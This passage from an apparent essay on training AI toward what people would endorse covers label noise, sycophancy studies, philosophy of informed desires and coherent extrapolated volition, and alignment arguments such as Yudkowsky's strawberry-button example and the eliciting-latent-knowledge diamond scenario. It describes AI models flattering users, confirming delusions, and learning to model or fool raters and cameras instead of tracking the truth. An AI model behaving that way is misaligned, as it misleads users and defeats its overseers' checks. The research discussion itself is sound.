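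Wu then used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the labels flipped, the data contain no information about what people prefer, and selection did not improve the responses, as scored by a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of responses it could choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

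Using language models as judges doesn't solve this. When Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the response they rejected, nine corrected the mistake almost every time. But when Wu urged models to switch, the typical model did so about 91% of the time.

### Advice that people like

Random inconsistency tends to cancel out across many raters. But if most people enjoy hearing that they were right, more ratings will only measure that enjoyment more precisely.

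*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how flattering advice affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel based on a post from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that the researchers had made either flattering or critical.

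Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and those who discussed a real conflict were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. But flattery made people surer that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined quarrels. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the imagined quarrels. In the messages that participants wrote to the other person, about 75% of people in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the flattering one.

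People did not need to trust the source to be swayed by it. In one experiment, half of the participants believed that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it thought less of the reply, but flattery affected both groups' views of the quarrel about equally.

Flattery is also hard to recognise. According to Stanford (2026), the AI models rarely told users directly that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Raters can't mark an answer down for flattery they don't recognise, even if they read it carefully.

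These experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Each participant also took part in a single sitting. Cheng and colleagues show that approval can rise while people become less willing to make up with the other person, but not that participants later wished they had received different advice.

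*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. People normally prefer close friends and family over an AI for discussing personal problems. The flattering AI weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale relative to the neutral one, which is a small effect. Feeling understood seemed to explain more of this effect than becoming more certain did.

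More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' ratings of an ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from their ratings of two deliberately sycophantic versions. One possible reason is that the ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic.

How much agreement is too much depends on what people use the assistant for. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than strangers with no stake in the quarrel did. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critical letter in *Science*, they accept that no single human baseline is right for an AI that serves as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. A close friend might side with Ana more often than a stranger would, or feel freer to tell her she is being unfair.

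### When users act on what they approved

In the flattery experiments, people rated advice before acting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) gives some evidence of what users think afterwards. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

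A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study. "Acted on" means the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

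| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | How common severe cases were | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when users had acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | the AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | above baseline | above baseline |
| Value judgements | the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | above baseline | below baseline |
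| Actions | the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | above baseline | below baseline |

Severe cases were rare, but mild ones occurred in roughly one in every 50 to 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The model's grades are approximate. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's grade, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A mild case that the model graded as moderate would pass, even though the analysis of ratings depends on the boundary between mild and moderate.

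The approval ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, in which users pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Ana's case is close to the bottom row of the table. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not earlier and later ratings by the same users, so their results don't show that people approve at first and change their minds once they see the consequences. The method also partly explains the lower approval, because the researchers often identified distorted actions and value judgements by looking for regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs down.

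With false beliefs, the usual sign was that a user had acted on the belief, and most of these users went on believing it. Their high ratings make sense, because someone who thinks Claude helped her uncover a conspiracy has no reason to give it a low rating. Asking for the rating later would help only if she had learned by then that the belief was false.

The ratings are voluntary, and Anthropic notes that they probably over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly. Users rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The researchers could see regret only if a user voiced it in the same conversation. Ana would have had to reopen the chat a week later and tell Claude she wished she had waited. The study therefore can't show what share of the messages people approve of they later regret.

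Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies and selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so a trained reward model doesn't have to share the preferences users show in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

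### Ordinary tasks and better conditions

Most requests are not like Ana's. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in the Claude study, and a programmer can run the code before rating it. Someone who asks for a soup recipe can judge it well enough by reading it, and better after making and eating the soup. In such cases approval is easy to collect, and a developer can learn much of what she needs to know from it. Inconsistent ratings may not matter much here either, since people waver most when they see little difference between two answers.

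Developers can also improve the conditions under which people judge by showing sources next to an answer, hiring raters with relevant expertise, or allowing more time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared an AI's behaviours in groups on an interactive display instead of two at a time. After the same amount of time, the new display led to a better-trained AI in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a result at least as good about one time in six. The experts also used the standard display first, so practice may have helped them with the new one.

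Better conditions could also help people judge personal advice. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. If the assistant explained how the brother might see the quarrel, Ana could judge the draft with him in mind. Some researchers instead change when people judge, by training models on feedback given in hindsight. None of these changes guarantees good judgment, because a model trained on approval can also learn to mislead the people who judge it.

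Careful judgement also takes longer. *PERSONAJUDGE* reports that collecting a verdict with the rater's reasons took about six times as long as collecting the verdict alone. For soup recipes, a developer would probably learn more from six quick verdicts than from one with reasons. But if the raters are judging a message that ends a partnership and none of them has heard the brother's side, all six quick verdicts would leave it out.

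## What people would endorse after reflection

Ana's regret about her message seems to deserve more weight than the high rating she gave the draft while she was angry, because she has since heard her brother's side and had a week to think. But a week is an arbitrary cutoff, and after a month she might decide that the message was right after all. Anyone who wants an assistant to act on what she would endorse after reflection has to specify how long she reflects, what she knows by then, and whether she reflects alone.

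"What people would endorse after reflection" can mean three things. Sometimes it means what a person affirms after actually thinking about the question, which we can learn by asking them. Philosophers more often mean what the person would affirm if they had all the relevant information and reasoned without mistakes, though nobody has ever been in that position. Some writers mean what a group of such idealised people would agree on.

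What a person would endorse after more thought can differ from what she would endorse with full information, and from what everyone involved would agree on. Suppose Ana thinks hard for a week and regrets the message, but her brother has lied to her about the firm's accounts. If she knew the true figures, she would endorse it. If Ana, her brother and their employees all knew everything relevant, they might agree that a partner should give notice before leaving but still disagree about whether Ana should leave.

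### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict can crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt called this second desire, about which desire to act on, a *second-order volition*. Ana may want to hurt her brother and also wish she weren't acting on that desire. If so, Frankfurt's distinction gives a sense in which she doesn't want the harsh message, however angry she is.

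Ana could have both desires during the quarrel, without new information or time to think. That makes the account easy to apply, but her desire about her desires can be as hasty or ill-informed as any other. If her parents taught her that leaving the family firm is shameful, she may wish she didn't want to leave, even if she would keep that desire after thinking about it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) cites a further objection from the philosopher Michael Smith that, if reasons for action come only from desires, it is unclear why a desire about desires should outrank a stronger ordinary one.

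### Advice from a better-informed self

Other accounts are based on what a person would want if she knew more. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, for whom the better of two options for someone is the one she prefers, leaving morality aside, once she is fully acquainted with both. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still be better off eating it.

Richard Brandt's 1979 version resembles a course of therapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind as vividly as she can. The desires she still has afterwards count as rational. If Ana wants to punish her brother because she wrongly believes he took money from the firm, that desire should fade as she goes over the real accounts.

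In 1986 Peter Railton imagined a fully informed and clear-headed version of a person, and asked what this advisor would want her actual self to want. That can differ from what the advisor would want for herself. A fully informed Ana would not need to phone her brother to ask for his side, because she would already know it, but she would want the actual Ana to call him.

In 1989, David Lewis argued that valuing something is desiring to desire it. He held that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. These conditions mainly concern imagination. Sobel notes that Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Ana would have to picture fully what the next year would be like with and without the partnership, but she wouldn't need to know the firm's tax history.

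### Comparing lives from the inside

In the mid-1990s Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all doubted that anyone could be informed enough for these accounts to work. David Velleman had published similar criticism in 1988. The problem is that a person can know some things only by experiencing them, and one experience can rule out another. In Sobel's example, an advisor who compares all the first kisses a person might have had would need to experience each of them, but after one, none of the others would be a first kiss. Likewise, Ana can't know from experience both what it is like never to have doubted her brother and what it is like to have forgiven him.

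Even if the advisor forgot each experience before the next began, she would have to compare them from memory at the end. Someone who remembers twenty first kisses is in a very different position from someone who has just had one.

This objection seems serious for any theory that ranks all the lives a person could lead. It is weaker when Ana compares sending a message tonight with sending it next week, because she has had similar experiences and can predict both outcomes fairly well. Sobel himself still considers informed desires the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, although he doesn't claim to have answered the objection.

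### Why the better-informed self should have a say

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, it isn't obvious why Ana should listen to one. In 2005 David Enoch put this challenge to philosophers who think that a person's desires determine what is good for her. He compared idealising desires to keeping a watch's battery charged. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we wouldn't have that reason to charge it. Similarly, if Ana's desires determine what is good for her, it isn't clear why they should be idealised first.

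Similarly, improving Ana's judgement makes sense if there is an independent truth about what is good for her. If her desires determine what is good for her, Enoch sees no reason to replace her actual desires with improved ones, except that the improved ones give more plausible answers. He thinks adjusting a theory until it gives the right answers isn't enough to justify the replacement.

Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance isn't, in a sense, a desire for the option as it really is. He compares the idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. She might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever comes first. We can see that these steps improve the test without knowing her favourite in advance, because they give her an accurate impression of each flavour and let her own liking decide. Sobel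 also denies that relying on informed desires would alienate people from their own good. Visitors normally ask locals about restaurants without fearing that the desires they form in response will be alien to them.

The reply gives a good reason to make the idealised Ana better informed, but no reason to make her kinder or more consistent, unless those traits help her see her options accurately. Enoch answered Sobel's article in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Their dispute matters for what an assistant should aim at. If Enoch is right that idealising makes sense only where there is an independent truth, the assistant should aim at what is good for Ana, and what she would endorse is evidence of that. If Sobel is right, the assistant should aim at her informed desires.

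### Extrapolating everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) was looking for a goal to give a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

The extrapolation from what Fred asks for to what he wants is so short that we barely notice it. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know what code he would want a safe AI to have. He would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he became. Yudkowsky describes such difficulties with three measures he calls provisional.

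| Measure | Meaning | What it could look like for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now | short if she agrees to wait as soon as she hears the reason, long if the reason makes no sense to her at all |
| Spread | how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | she makes up with her brother in half of the ways the week could go, and leaves the firm in the other half |
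| Muddle | how far the wishes contradict each other | she would resent staying and would also resent having left |

*Coherent extrapolated volition* is what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Some of these conditions involve more than having better information. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Most people would agree, but Sobel's ice-cream argument doesn't support leaving it out, since Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like.

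Yudkowsky combines people's volitions by weighing their strength and clarity as well as their number. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also requires much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

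The method may therefore produce only a few broad prohibitions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description, limits the method to what most extrapolated people would predictably want in common, such as not being turned into paperclips. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a puzzle about a mathematical game. If wants depend this much on a person's society, much of what people care about may never converge. Yudkowsky's rules allow for that, but they then give little guidance on whether Ana should leave her brother's firm.

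Yudkowsky also warns people against doing this to their friends, because people are bad at it and too eager to interfere in others' lives for their own good. So if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his answer.

### When the order of the arguments decides

Suppose Ana hasn't sent the message yet. A friend tells her that business partners owe each other only what their contract requires. An aunt tells her that nobody should leave a brother without hearing him out. Whichever argument Ana heard first would persuade her. She would then think the aunt was trying to make her feel guilty if she had talked to the friend first, or that the friend was using the contract as an excuse if she had talked to the aunt first.

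Ana sends the message if she talks to the friend first, but not if she talks to the aunt first. In either order, she hears both arguments, learns the same facts and makes no error of logic.

We can't use full information to decide which Ana to believe, because both have it. Brandt's therapy may change neither, since going over the facts again reminds each of the principle she already accepts. The two versions of Railton's advisor give opposite advice. Both Anas can imagine the coming year accurately, as Lewis requires, and each may want to have the desires she acts on, as in Frankfurt's account. Unlike Sobel's taster, who can cleanse her palate between flavours, Ana can't return to the state she was in before she heard the first argument.

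The two versions of Ana might come to agree if they kept reflecting, but nothing guarantees it. Ana could notice that the order of the arguments had swayed her and discount whichever came first, or a further argument could bring both versions to the same view. That may often happen, but each new argument could also divide them further, and ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 different orders.

Another option is to let Ana decide how she should reflect. Yudkowsky's definition includes this, since he wants people's wishes extrapolated in the way they would wish. But Ana's present wishes about reflection may be poor ones, since she might want to hear only from her friend while she is angry. If we instead use the wishes she would have after reflecting, we still need to know how she reflected. Asking her afterwards whether she reflected well doesn't help either, because she will be glad of the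 order she followed, whether she talked first to her friend or to her aunt.

It may be better to accept some disagreement and look for what the two Anas have in common. For instance, neither might want to include the cruel line about their father. When the outcome is unpredictable, Yudkowsky would have the AI keep options open until people have decided. This is sensible advice for Ana, who can send the message later but can't take it back. But waiting isn't always neutral. For example, if the partnership agreement renews automatically on Friday, waiting until Saturday means staying in the partnership.

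### What people do with a second look

Ana and her two advisors are invented, and real people may be harder to sway. Economists have studied one form of reflection in the laboratory by showing people that their choices conflict with principles they have accepted.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules. Transitivity, for example, requires a person who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Accepting a rule could affect participants' pay, because the experimenters might then use it to choose for them. Participants accepted six standard rules about 85% of the time. They accepted perverse control rules, such as one requiring them to choose C over A in the same case, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

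Participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and could change either, both or neither. In 47% of these conflicts they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. They left just over a third of the conflicts unchanged.

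So people often treat a broken rule as their own mistake once they see it. But some of the revisions may come more from deference than from insight. In a shorter online experiment, people who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their choices to follow the rules, though Nielsen and Rehbeck call that analysis suggestive. Leaving a conflict unresolved also isn't always a failure of reflection. One of the six rules requires that an option chosen from a larger set still be chosen when one of the rejected options is removed. Sen's dinner guest has a good reason to break this rule when he declines the last apple.

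Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time to test whether people revised their choices more often after breaking a standard rule than after breaking a control rule. People did so for transitivity and for the rule that Sen's guest breaks, but there was no robust sign of it for the other four rules. A new online experiment with 451 participants confirmed the pattern for the guest's rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

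The failure to find an effect for the other four is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were few people to compare with. Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix reports that the 110 laboratory participants accepted control rules only 72 times in all, or about 12 times per rule. Bayle and colleagues cite separate evidence from an experiment in which people kept breaking independence, the rule that people break in the Allais pattern, after reading arguments for it. Reflection may not remove those choices, because people may really want to make them.

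Time to reconsider can also undo the effect of a sales trick. People are more likely to buy a product when a slightly worse version is placed next to it, which researchers call the *attraction effect*. *Fast then slow* (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2023) tracked people's choices as they revised them. The effect grew at first, then shrank to nothing in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. More time helped people find the better option when there was one. The effect remained large only when the two main options were equally valuable, because thinking longer then gave people no reason to drop their first choice.

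Moral questions often have no independent measure of which option is better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios concerned whether it is worse to cause harm as a means than as a side effect. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups', and it substantially changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is troubling because people often check their verdicts against their principles. If the order has already influenced the principles, that check may just confirm a verdict that the order produced.

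*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), by the same two researchers, reports that time to reflect reduced neither the effect of order nor the effect of wording. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. One scenario was the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by letting it kill one. Another was a version of an epidemic problem in which people's choices depend on whether the description counts lives saved or deaths. Philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other academics.

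A pause during a study allows much less reflection than a week of thinking and talking, and these puzzles had no consequences for the people who answered them. The results also concern groups, so they don't show that every philosopher would have changed her mind if she had seen the cases in another order. Still, philosophers are trained to reflect on such questions, so the experiments make it hard to assume that careful people will reach the same conclusion whatever they hear first.

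For reflection in groups, the closest real practice is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. The second set of answers shows what people thought after that particular event, but a different event might have led them to different views. Organisers could test this by giving similar groups the same material in different orders and comparing the results.

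### What there is to track

It is harder to establish what Ana would have affirmed under better conditions than what she did affirm after her week of thinking. But there can still be a fact about it, just as it can be a fact that a glass would have broken if someone had dropped it. Fred, for example, would ask for box B whether he learned about the diamond on Monday or Tuesday, from a friend or by looking inside.

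We can put this more exactly. Let x be a choice, such as sending the message, and let

E(x) = the share of reasonable ways of reflecting after which the person stands by x

For Fred and box B, E is close to 1, so we can say that he would endorse getting that box. If E were close to 0, we could say that he would reject it. For Ana and the message, E is 0.5 if we count only the two orders and weight them equally. In that case, there is no further fact about which Ana is right, unless there is an independent truth about what she should do, like the independent time in Enoch's watch example.

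Someone has to decide what "reasonable" covers in the formula. Nearly everyone would exclude brainwashing, but it is much less clear whether to exclude a persuasive aunt. Such decisions could determine the answer for Ana, but they hardly matter for Fred, since almost any way of learning where the diamond is leads him to the same box.

A concept of reflective endorsement can therefore track what a person would endorse in cases like Fred's, including many where the person has a false belief or hasn't noticed a conflict in their own choices. In cases like Ana's, it can track at most how her answer varies with the way she reflects. If an assistant confidently tells Ana what she would endorse, it has in effect chosen whether she hears from her friend or her aunt first.

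## When a learned concept counts as tracking one attitude rather than another

When all four attitudes agree, as they do about the soup recipe, we can't tell which of them a model's value concept tracks. Four models whose value concepts each tracked a different attitude would give the same verdicts and do equally well in training.

Only cases where the attitudes conflict can show which one a concept tracks. The table lists the recipe first, then three ways Ana's quarrel with her brother could have gone.

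| What happens | Stated preference | Approval on inspection | Revealed preference | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a soup recipe, likes it, cooks it and has no regrets | for | for | for | for |
| She asks for the harsh message, rates the draft highly, sends it and regrets it after a week's thought | for | for | for | against |
| She asks for it and rates the draft highly, but doesn't send it, and after a week's thought she is glad | for | for | against | against |
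| She asks for it, dislikes the draft when she reads it and deletes it, and after a week's thought she is glad | for | against | against | against |

We can ask a model to judge the message in each of the last three rows, then compare its verdicts with the columns. If it rates all three as good, it is following what Ana asked for. If it rejects only the draft she disliked, it is following her approval. If it rates only the message she sent as good, its verdicts match her behaviour, and if it rejects all three, they match what she endorses on reflection.

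A model can also give the wrong verdict because it fails to predict an attitude. It might rate messages by what Ana would endorse but fail to predict her regret. It would then rate the message she sent as good, just as a model that follows her approval would. The tester has to give the model enough information to predict all four attitudes, and check separately that it can predict them. The test also needs cases where most reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer, because otherwise neither verdict would show that the model tracks reflective endorsement.

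Three rows about one quarrel wouldn't be enough to show which attitude a concept tracks. A model might go by people's instructions when they ask for code and by what they would likely regret when they ask about their families, so testers need many cases of each kind of request.

### Labels come at the end of a chain

Developers train reward models on comparisons that include cases where the attitudes disagree, but the label in these cases always records the rater's approval. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a general reason to expect trouble from such labels.

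He imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the AI's webcam. Another presses a button whenever she sees something on the pedestal that looks like a strawberry. Her button press is the label, and it comes at the end of a chain of causes:

a strawberry grows → someone puts it on the pedestal → the second person sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

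The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry. Suppose the person labeling examples slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries explains that label, but a concept of whatever makes her press the button can, because it can include the banana peel. Similarly, a concept of what she believes to be a strawberry explains why she pressed the button for a convincing fake. Both concepts also cover the ordinary cases, since real strawberries make her press the button too. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently capable AI, the most accurate model of the labels will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

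An AI with that concept could succeed by making a plastic strawberry, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. Experiments wouldn't correct the concept, because if the AI makes a fake to find out whether fakes count, she presses the button and confirms that they do. The AI could also fool a third person who had an override button.

The problem may also appear late. An AI that understands strawberries but not people has to explain the labels in terms of strawberries. It might switch to a concept of the labeller's judgement only when it understands her well enough for that concept to predict the labels better, and by then the designers may have stopped checking.

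A rater comparing two drafts of Ana's message likewise clicks after he has read and judged them. Ana's endorsement comes later, so it doesn't cause the rating. Both depend on what is in the draft, such as the cruel line about her father. A concept of what Ana would endorse therefore predicts the rating only to the extent that the rater reacts to the things she will later care about.

### What a hundred mistakes are worth

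How much the labels favour a model of the rater depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons. In 900 of them, the rater picked the better answer. In the other 100, the user was upset, and the rater picked a worse but more flattering answer. The reward model could predict these labels using a concept of what is good or a concept of what this rater will pick.

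A standard way to compare two explanations is to count the bits needed to describe each one and then to encode the labels using it. A label to which the explanation assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising label takes more bits than an expected one. Reward-model training uses the same penalty for labels, but usually with natural logarithms.

A learner that uses "good" does best if it expects the better answer to win 90% of the time. The labels then cost

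900 × log₂(1/0.9) + 100 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 137 + 332 = 469 bits

or about 0.469 bits each. A perfect model of the rater predicts every label with certainty, so the labels cost it nothing. It is the cheaper explanation overall if its description is less than 469 bits longer than that of "good".

At eight bits per character, 469 bits can encode about 58 characters of ordinary text. "Picks the flattering reply when the user is upset" has 49 characters. A learner that already has the concepts of flattery and of being upset can therefore add the rater's weakness to its concept of "good" and still save bits overall.

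Suppose instead that the rater made his 100 mistakes by misclicking at random. Nobody could predict which clicks would be wrong, however much they knew about him. Like "good", the best model of the rater would give the better answer a 90% chance of winning and need 469 bits to encode the labels. The model of the rater takes longer to describe, so "good" is the shorter explanation overall.

Whether mistakes are random depends on what data the learner has. Suppose the data include the time of each click, and the rater made 80 of his 100 mistakes in the last 200 comparisons of the day, when he was tired. A learner that assigns a 40% probability of a mistake to each late comparison and 2.5% to each earlier one needs about 329 bits to encode the mistakes. That is 140 fewer than if it assigned the same probability all day, though it still can't predict any particular mistake. Similarly, the scarf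 label looks random to an AI that can't see the floor of the control room.

The advantage of modelling the rater grows with the amount of data. If he keeps making the same kind of mistake in 10% of cases, 10,000 comparisons allow the model of him an extra 4,690 bits, while the description of his habits needn't get any longer. Christiano (2021) concludes more generally, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, that if people keep collecting labels, sometimes make mistakes and take no special steps to deal with them, training will end up with a model that predicts the people. He expects this however strongly the learner initially favoured the alternative. Reducing the mistakes from 10% to 1% lowers the allowance for 1,000 labels from 469 bits to 81.

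Training a neural network doesn't literally minimise this sum, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what a network will learn. The model of the rater may also be the shorter one. In an illustration with invented figures, Christiano assigns 10,000 bits to answering questions honestly and 1,000 bits to predicting how people would answer them. A model that already predicts people well only has to look up what they would write. To answer honestly, it also needs rules for putting everything else it represents into human language.

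### Why the better concept might still win

One reply is that a learner may find simple concepts first. If "good" is simple and explains most of the labels, the model might learn it early, and developers could stop training before the model learns the raters' habits.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, respond to Yudkowsky's argument by name and think developers can probably deal with mistakes in the labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, so the model would not have to copy people's arbitrary choices. They could recheck the few labels that have an unusually large effect on what the model learns. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a rater might be wrong. The labels don't have to be perfect if the learner has an initial bias towards the intended concept. For example, if the description of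 "good" were 600 bits shorter than that of the rater, describing "good" and listing the 100 mistakes about flattery would still take fewer bits than describing the rater.

Value may also be a natural category that many different learners would arrive at. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) illustrates the idea with trees. To predict what happens some distance from a tree, we rarely need to know the positions of its molecules, and the concept "tree" summarises most of what we do need. Many kinds of neural network trained only to make predictions represent trees in some simple way. Wentworth expected something similar for people and, less directly, for their values. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values.

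If they do, a reward model built on such a network could predict ratings well by using that representation. Wentworth hopes that the ratings are good enough to point to it but too noisy for the model to work out how people produced them. The example shows how narrow the range of suitable data could be. Suppose the description of the rater is 5,000 bits longer than that of "good", and he makes predictable mistakes in 10% of cases. Then using "good" gives a shorter total description of the ratings up to about 10,700 comparisons, and modeling the rater gives a shorter one after that.

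Wentworth said the window might not exist. Assuming the network represents human values, he put the chance that training would lock onto them at 10–20%, and he gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term. He worried most that developers would try different training objectives and keep the AIs that seemed to do what people want. That would select for AIs that look good, which is the original problem on a larger scale.

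In later comments, he was fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural categories. He was much less sure about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree. One commenter divided "human values" into what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection and what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. The commenter had no idea what the philosopher would conclude, and wouldn't recognise it even after seeing ten examples. A model could learn the ordinary meaning from text without any theory of natural categories, but the commenter considered that meaning contradictory and full of virtue signalling.

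This makes the argument less reassuring about reflective endorsement than about value in general. What people like when they see it is also a useful category for predicting their behavior, and probably more useful than what they would endorse on reflection, because people act on their reactions every day. A learner biased toward natural categories could easily learn approval instead.

### When the labels contain no mistakes

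Removing every mistake wouldn't guarantee that training finds the intended concept. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that protects a diamond in a building full of machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show under different plans for the machinery. People watch the forecasts and prefer the plans that look good. But a plan may look good only because someone puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor must represent this trick in some way, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly.

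The researchers want to add a *reporter*, a part that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, would do well on these cases by translating what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. Another, the *human simulator*, would do equally well by working out what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks identical on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

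Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would favour the direct translator, then try to construct a case where each one fails. In one such method, a person could stage a theft that fools the people watching, and the researchers could use her account of what happened as the label. This would penalise a reporter that imitates the people she fooled. But a reporter could instead imitate a very thorough person who checks for every trick that humans could think of. It would answer every question about the staged thefts correctly and still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

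Another method is to prefer simpler reporters. The direct translator needs something like a dictionary, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, so this method seems to favour the direct translator as long as the dictionary is shorter. The dictionary can become longer than the model of a person if the predictor describes the world in a very large and unfamiliar way.

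They also consider penalizing the reporter for using results from the end of the causal chain, such as the finished video, which the predictor computes late. In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so well that nobody could notice a theft, and will take the diamond later only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

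Christiano and colleagues constructed these as worst cases and ran no experiments on them, so a method that fails in one of them might still work on every AI that anyone builds. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he writes that many of the optimistic researchers he has talked to expect to find a way to get sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly, including on questions that people couldn't have answered.

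### From diamonds to values

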